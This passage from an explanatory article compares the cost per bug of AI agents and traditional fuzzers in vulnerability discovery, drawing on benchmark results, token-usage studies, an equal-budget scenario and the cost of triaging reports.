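The AIxCC figure is a cost per task. A team could spend $152 on a task and find nothing.

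#### Failures and repeated trials

FuzzingBrain V2's successful searches cost an average of $19.40 on a recent change and $35.20 on a whole program. The $49.60 figure is higher because it includes failed searches. By Sheng and colleagues' breakdown, about $945 of the $1,785.60, or 53%, went to four bugs the system never found. Stopping unpromising searches earlier could save much of this money, but it would sometimes end a search that was about to find a bug.

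The OSS-CRS figure is a range because the published results don't make clear whether one trial's $17.07 covers a whole task or a single bug. The benchmark groups 304 bugs into 117 tasks. The 244 bugs Claude Code found in three trials cost about $25 each if the price is per task and about $64 each if it is per bug. A single trial found about 191 of the bugs on average and two more trials added about 53, so on either reading each additional bug cost roughly seven times as much as one from the first trial.

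OSS-CRS's smaller test of five agents shows the same pattern across models. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 spent $10.91 per trial and found 47 of the 51 bugs, while Opencode with GLM-5.1 spent $2.11 and found 43. Opencode is the better choice on average cost alone, but someone who badly needs to find four more bugs may still prefer Claude Code.

This is easier to see in the Gondar test, which includes a fuzzer. Jazzer alone cost $97.92 and exploited eight vulnerabilities, or $12.24 each. Gondar with GPT-5 cost more than five times as much per bug on average. But Jazzer could not have found the other vulnerabilities for $12.24 each. When Fleischer and colleagues raised its budget to $3,263.95, it still exploited eight, at $408 each.

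The cost of each additional bug is a more useful measure. Gondar with GLM-5 found 35 bugs to Jazzer's eight for an extra $294, or $11 per additional bug. Using Gemini 2.5 Pro instead of GLM-5 raised the total to 41 for a further $2,659, or about $440 per additional bug. Team Atlanta emphasises GLM-5's value for money, which is probably the right conclusion for most buyers.

### Where the tokens go

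Lu and Chen's team also studied what agents use their tokens for. They ran agents on ten CyberGym tasks, first unaided and then with each of four published methods for saving money. The 200 runs used 777 million tokens in all, and the researchers labelled every step by its purpose.

Finding and understanding the relevant code took 43.1% of the tokens, and reasoning about what might be wrong and how to trigger it took another 17.3%, for a total of 60.4%. The two categories are hard to separate. When the researchers revised their labels, they moved a large share of the tokens from the first to the second, but the total barely changed.

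A fuzzer's attempts are so cheap mainly because it doesn't try to understand the code. Agents do, and most of their failures start there. The researchers traced 69% of the blame for the 67 failed runs to the same two activities. Agents also failed when they did not test their ideas. In 38 runs the agent never got a result back from trying an input, and all 38 failed.

The choice of scaffold affected cost more than any of the saving methods did. With the same DeepSeek model, OpenCode crashed all ten programs for $8.58, or $0.86 per success, while Cybench, another scaffold, crashed five for $49.34, or $9.87 per success. Each task was run only once, but an elevenfold gap is unlikely to be all luck.

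The four cost-saving methods mostly failed to reduce costs. One compresses the agent's history, another uses a cheap model to rank suspicions before the main agent starts, a third supplies coverage feedback, and the last gives the agent a map of the code. The researchers compared 160 assisted runs with unaided runs of the same agent on the same task. Both runs succeeded and the assisted run cost less in only 39 comparisons (24.4%). All four methods raised OpenCode's cost, by 18 to 31%.

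Two of the results show that a saving can mislead. Ranking suspicions first cut the main model's bill for Codex by 39%, but the ranking cost so much that the total rose by 15%. Compressing Codex's history cut its total bill by 26%, but on the seven tasks that Codex solved both with and without compression, the bill rose by 10%. The total can fall because the agent fails sooner, even when the tasks it solves cost more.

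The team then built a tool, AVRI, to reduce the agent's repeated reading. It works out how input reaches a suspicious operation and what values would make that operation unsafe, then saves the result for the agent to look up later. On 20 tasks, AVRI reduced the cost by 18.0% for Codex and 23.7% for OpenCode without reducing the number of successes. These savings are useful, but a company with a poor scaffold would save far more by switching to a better one.

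### What fuzzing costs

Processor time for fuzzing is cheap enough that people often treat it as free. Fleischer and colleagues priced it at $0.05132 per core per hour, Amazon's rate for a comparable rented machine, so running one core for a year costs about $450.

Published costs per bug for fuzzing are rare. Jazzer's $12.24 is one, and others can be calculated from experiments. Böhme and colleagues' 2022 comparison of ten fuzzers used 110,400 core-hours, which would cost about $5,700 at the same rate, and found 235 distinct bugs, or $24 each. The researchers chose programs with many known bugs, so this figure understates the cost for well-tested software.

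It also leaves out the cost of checking the reports. Two engineers had to review the 409 that remained after automatic deduplication. If each report took an hour at $100, the review would cost $40,900, or $174 per bug, which is seven times the cost of the computing.

For OSS-Fuzz, the estimate of 58 core-years per vulnerability becomes about $26,000 at Amazon's rate, far more than any agent in the table spent per bug. But the estimate is rough, and Google surely pays less than Amazon's customers do. The less plausible estimate of 46 core-hours gives $2.36. With a range that wide, nobody outside Google can say whether agents find bugs more cheaply than OSS-Fuzz does. Google's spending also buys protection against new mistakes, which a cost per bug doesn't measure.

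Most of the cost of setting up a fuzzing campaign is labour, and someone has to keep repairing the build and harnesses for as long as the fuzzing continues.

Language models are making some of this work much cheaper. *From Documentation to Zero-day Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes PDFuzzer, which uses a model to help fuzz the JavaScript engines inside PDF readers. A complete run cost $61 to $92 in model charges, depending on the model. Asking a model to write every test directly cost $76 to $175 and took a minute or more per test, while PDFuzzer produced three to 20 tests a second. *SeedSmith* (2026) has a model write starting inputs for a fuzzer. This cost $2.11 and $4.50 for two targets in a PDF library, or less than a cent per input. These figures exclude the time people spent building the tools.

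The V8 results would have been a good opportunity to compare costs, since Fuzzilli and Big Sleep found nearly the same number of vulnerabilities. Groß gave no cost per bug because Google has worked more on ClusterFuzz's efficiency than on Big Sleep's and has tuned neither to find bugs as cheaply as possible. A cost comparison now would partly reflect how much engineering each system had received. That is a fair reason to wait, but Google could still publish the raw spending and let readers allow for the difference.

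### One budget, two methods

The closest published comparison to an equal-budget test is Gondar with GPT-5 against the larger Jazzer run, which Gondar won easily for less money. Both started with working harnesses, so the test leaves out the cost of building them, which is often the largest cost of fuzzing.

Suppose a company has $10,000 to search C libraries that nobody has fuzzed properly and to check the resulting reports. Each report takes an engineer an hour to check, at $100 an hour.

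In the OpenBSD figures, an agent run costs $20 and one run in 25 produces a report, so each report costs $500 in tokens, plus $100 to check. If 94% of reports are valid, as on Anthropic's dashboard, a confirmed bug costs about $640, and the budget pays for 16.

The fuzzer's cost can be estimated from the FuzzingBrain group's work on Chromium's libraries, where 472 harnesses led to 82 crashes, 30 of which the group reported as vulnerabilities. That is about 16 harnesses and 2.7 crashes to check per bug. If each harness runs for 100 core-hours, which costs $5.13, and a model writes each harness for $5, the harnesses and processor time cost about $160 per bug. Checking the crashes adds $273, so each bug costs about $430 and the budget buys 23.

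Changing one assumption at a time gives:

| Assumption | Agent's bugs | Fuzzer's bugs |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 16 | 23 |
| Processor time costs twice as much | 16 | 19 |
| An agent's run costs $10 | 27 | 23 |
| Each report takes four hours to check | 10 | 8 |
| A harness costs $50 | 16 | 9 |
| An engineer spends a day on each harness ($800) | 16 | 1 |

The cost of a harness matters most. As it rises, the fuzzer's total falls from 23 bugs to one, while nothing else in the table changes either total as much as threefold. The two methods break even at about $18 per harness. With hand-written harnesses the agent finds far more bugs, and with very cheap ones the fuzzer has a small lead that a fall in token prices could erase.

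The longer checking time hurts the fuzzer more because nearly two-thirds of the crashes from machine-written harnesses were not worth reporting. An automatic check that filtered out most of these crashes would help the fuzzer more than faster processors would.

The example has a serious weakness because the two yields come from different software. OpenBSD has had decades of careful review, while the FuzzingBrain group chose libraries with poor fuzz coverage, so the comparison probably favors the fuzzer. Where good harnesses already exist and have run for years, the fuzzer avoids the setup cost but finds few new bugs, so the agent would probably cost less per bug.

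### Falling prices and free access

The cost of finding bugs with AI agents is falling quickly. In *The falling cost of a hack*, Xint, which sells a bug-finding system, reports testing seven AI models on a critical V8 bug that was not in their training data. The best of the earlier models spent 25 hours and $350 without finding it. In July 2026 a model found it for $43, and in September one found it in 13 minutes for $4.24.

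That is a tenfold drop in about two months, but it was measured on a single bug that Xint already knew about. Like the $50 for the OpenBSD run, the $4.24 leaves out the cost of searching code that has no such bug. Benchmark costs have the same limit. SEC-bench's *OpenAI Codex (v0.115.0) + GPT-5.4 (xhigh)*, a results page for one agent on known V8 bugs, lists costs of about $2 to $12 each for many of the bugs the agent solved.

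These sources show no comparable trend for processor time, so a cost comparison from early 2026 is probably already unfair to agents. It may also have been unfair to fuzzers if it assumed that people would write the harnesses.

Published prices may also differ from the real cost of the work. OpenAI's $1.2 million is what the Linux search would cost at its API prices, the rates it charges customers to use its models through software. Kovacs reports that the model is unreleased, so nobody else can buy the same search. OpenAI's own cost of running the model could be higher or lower than $1.2 million, and if it were double, each exploit would cost about $2,560.

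Anthropic scanned radare2 for free, just as Google fuzzes open-source projects for free, so in both cases maintainers spend only the time needed to deal with the reports. Because free access doesn't show which method uses fewer resources, researchers comparing the two should use what the companies actually spend.

### Who pays for the checking

Contrast Security estimates that the findings from the $315 scan cost $128,000 to sort through, about 400 times as much as the scan. At $100 an hour, that is 1,280 hours of work. The exact ratio deserves little trust, because the estimate comes from a vendor by way of Smith's summary. It is also a worst case for agents in one respect, because people must confirm every finding from a scanner that only flags suspicious code. A system that must trigger a sanitizer before it reports anything does much of that checking itself.

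Models can do some of the sorting cheaply. *Sifting the Noise* (2026) found that agents that filter out false warnings cost between $0.003 and $0.19 per warning. At the top price, filtering all 23,019 of Anthropic's candidates from May would have cost about $4,300. But filters make mistakes, and people still have to check what gets through. In OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, an effort to find and fix bugs in open-source projects, software removes duplicates and likely false positives and sends the strongest evidence to security engineers, who confirm it by hand.

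After that the maintainers take over. TechSpot (2026) reports that the number of CVEs fixed in each Linux kernel release has risen from about 500 to nearly 2,000, largely because of bugs that AI found. If each of the extra 1,500 fixes takes one hour, they would occupy roughly four people full time for the nine or ten weeks between releases. An hour is probably too low, given Stenberg's experience that a single report to curl can take hours or days.

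Published costs per bug seldom include this labour. If kernel developers spent a day on each of the 948 flaws OpenAI found, at $800 a day, their time would add about $760,000 to the $1.2 million and raise the cost per flaw from $1,279 to about $2,080. OpenAI's proposed patches should save some of that time, unless developers have to redo them.

Fuzzing passes work to maintainers as well, but a fuzzer's reports arrive over years, whereas an agent can produce several hundred in two weeks.

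A company can make its own cost per bug look lower by checking less. Anthropic, for example, avoided paying for outside review of the reports it sent straight to maintainers, but the maintainers then had to check them.
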